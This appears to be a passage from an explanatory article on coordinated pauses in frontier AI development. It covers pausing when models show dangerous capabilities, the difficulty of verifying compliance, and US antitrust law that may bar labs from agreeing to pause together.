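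*Coordinated Pausing*, a plan written before any lab had made such proposals, avoids relying on a single score. Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work until they had adequate precautions. Labs could do this voluntarily, by agreement, through a shared auditor or under a legal requirement. The plan cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom said labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but agreeing on what counts as sufficiently dangerous is much harder.

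Every joint plan needs a way to check compliance. Fudan University notes that inspectors can see missile silos, but a lab can train a model out of sight in a private data centre. It adds that Anthropic itself considers AI harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could track. They would have more trouble detecting a better algorithm that gets the same result from fewer chips.

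Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A joint limit would help the leader stay ahead, which is a good reason for someone else to set it.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

American competition law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint pause is an agreement to delay products. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the "rule of reason," which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised the same month. The threat of lawsuits could deter labs even if they would eventually win.

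An article in the legal publication Lawfare proposes legal protection for responsible cooperation on safety. It argues that even without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. That would make it legally safer for labs to share test results or study a hazard together. A pause goes further than this kind of cooperation because it is meant to slow the product down.

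A joint pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told the two agencies that the main question is whether a collaboration hurts consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pause does both, at least for a while. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Labs could try to distinguish their case by showing that an accident would damage the whole market, but relying on that argument would be risky.

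Antitrust law leaves a lab free to pause alone, because doing so involves no agreement with a rival. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something labs could adopt individually, perhaps partly to avoid legal risk. But a public offer to stop if a named rival stops could look like an invitation to make an illegal agreement. The law therefore makes it risky for a lab to publicly make the conditional promise that would be most useful in an assurance game.

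Competitors may jointly ask the government for a rule, as the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories did. A law requiring every lab to pause would remove the problem. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not.
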